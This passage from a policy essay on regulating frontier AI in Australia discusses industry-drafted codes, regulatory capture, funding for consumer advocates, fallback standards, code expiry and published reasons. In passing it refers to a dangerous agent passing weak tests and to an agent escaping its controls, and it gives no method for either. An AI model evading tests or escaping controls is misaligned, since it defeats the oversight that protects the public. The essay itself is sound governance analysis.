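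ACCAN, which represents telecommunications consumers full time, is a partial model. The government funds it and recovers the money through charges on telecommunications companies. A similar charge on frontier developers could pay for a body with its own engineers, who would see the same test results as the regulator. The developers should have no say in who receives the money, since a group that relied on their goodwill would have the same conflict of interest as a certifier that depends on its customers.

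Even a well-funded group could not represent everyone. A hospital that fears cyberattacks may want developers to restrict a model, while a security researcher may want to use the same model to find flaws in the hospital's systems. Several groups should therefore take part, and at least one should be able to submit a rival draft.

The committee's proposal for independent experts inside companies would help with a different problem, which is learning about dangers before anybody drafts a rule. But the experts should report to the regulator, and the companies should not be able to dismiss them.

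A permanent parliamentary committee could examine the broader choices, such as how much risk to accept in return for medical or scientific benefits. It would be poorly placed to judge individual tests, but it could call witnesses and ask the regulator why it had approved those tests.

### Design choices

Broad duties in the law would do the most to limit the damage from a late or weak code. Under Australia's six duties, a developer would have to identify and reduce major risks whether or not a code existed. A code could then deal with technical questions, such as how to run a test, what an incident report should contain and how to protect a model from theft, but it should not settle how much risk the public must accept. Engineers can measure how much a model helps a beginner make a biological weapon, but Parliament or a regulator accountable to it should decide how much help is too much.

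The two are not always easy to separate. In the earlier example, the seemingly technical choice of 100 test tasks instead of 3,000 let a dangerous agent pass nine times out of ten. The regulator should therefore set the level of confidence a test has to provide and let developers propose ways to reach it.

A fallback standard that is ready before drafting starts would weaken industry's bargaining position and leave no gap if the draft failed. Suppose the regulator puts a basic standard into force, invites industry to propose something better, and keeps the basic standard if the draft fails. Developers get 60 days to draft, the public gets 30 days to comment, and the regulator takes 30 days to decide. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would roughly double during those four months, instead of growing 15-fold over a longer process.

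The first basic standard might still take a year to write, so most of the time saved would come from later revisions. Sixty days is also short. DIGI thought 120 days was too little for eight codes, though a single code on one technical subject should be much easier. More importantly, small developers and public-interest groups would have little time to respond, which is another reason to fund the latter in advance.

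Expiry dates would force a review of old tests. At METR's rate, time horizons grow tenfold in one year and 100-fold in two. This favours yearly expiry for lists of tests, though basic duties could last longer. When a code expires without a replacement, the fallback standard should apply automatically. Otherwise a developer that dislikes the code could benefit by delaying its replacement.

A regulator that can amend a draft can correct a small fault without rejecting the whole draft. eSafety lacked this power, but the SEC can add to or delete from FINRA's rules through its own public procedure. With a similar power, eSafety could have changed "systems, processes and/or technologies" back to "systems, processes and technologies" and accepted the rest of the code. Industry would reasonably object that it should not have to endorse rules it did not write. The regulator could answer that objection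 by identifying its own changes, and courts could review whether it had acted within the law.

Capture would be easier to detect if the regulator published its reasons, especially if it did so for approvals as well as refusals. It should say which safeguards it considered, which tests it relied on, who asked for each major change and why it rejected stronger alternatives. Some evidence would have to stay secret, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape. The regulator could publish a summary and give the full evidence to the AI Safety Institute and to public-interest experts with security clearance, who could say publicly whether the summary was fair.
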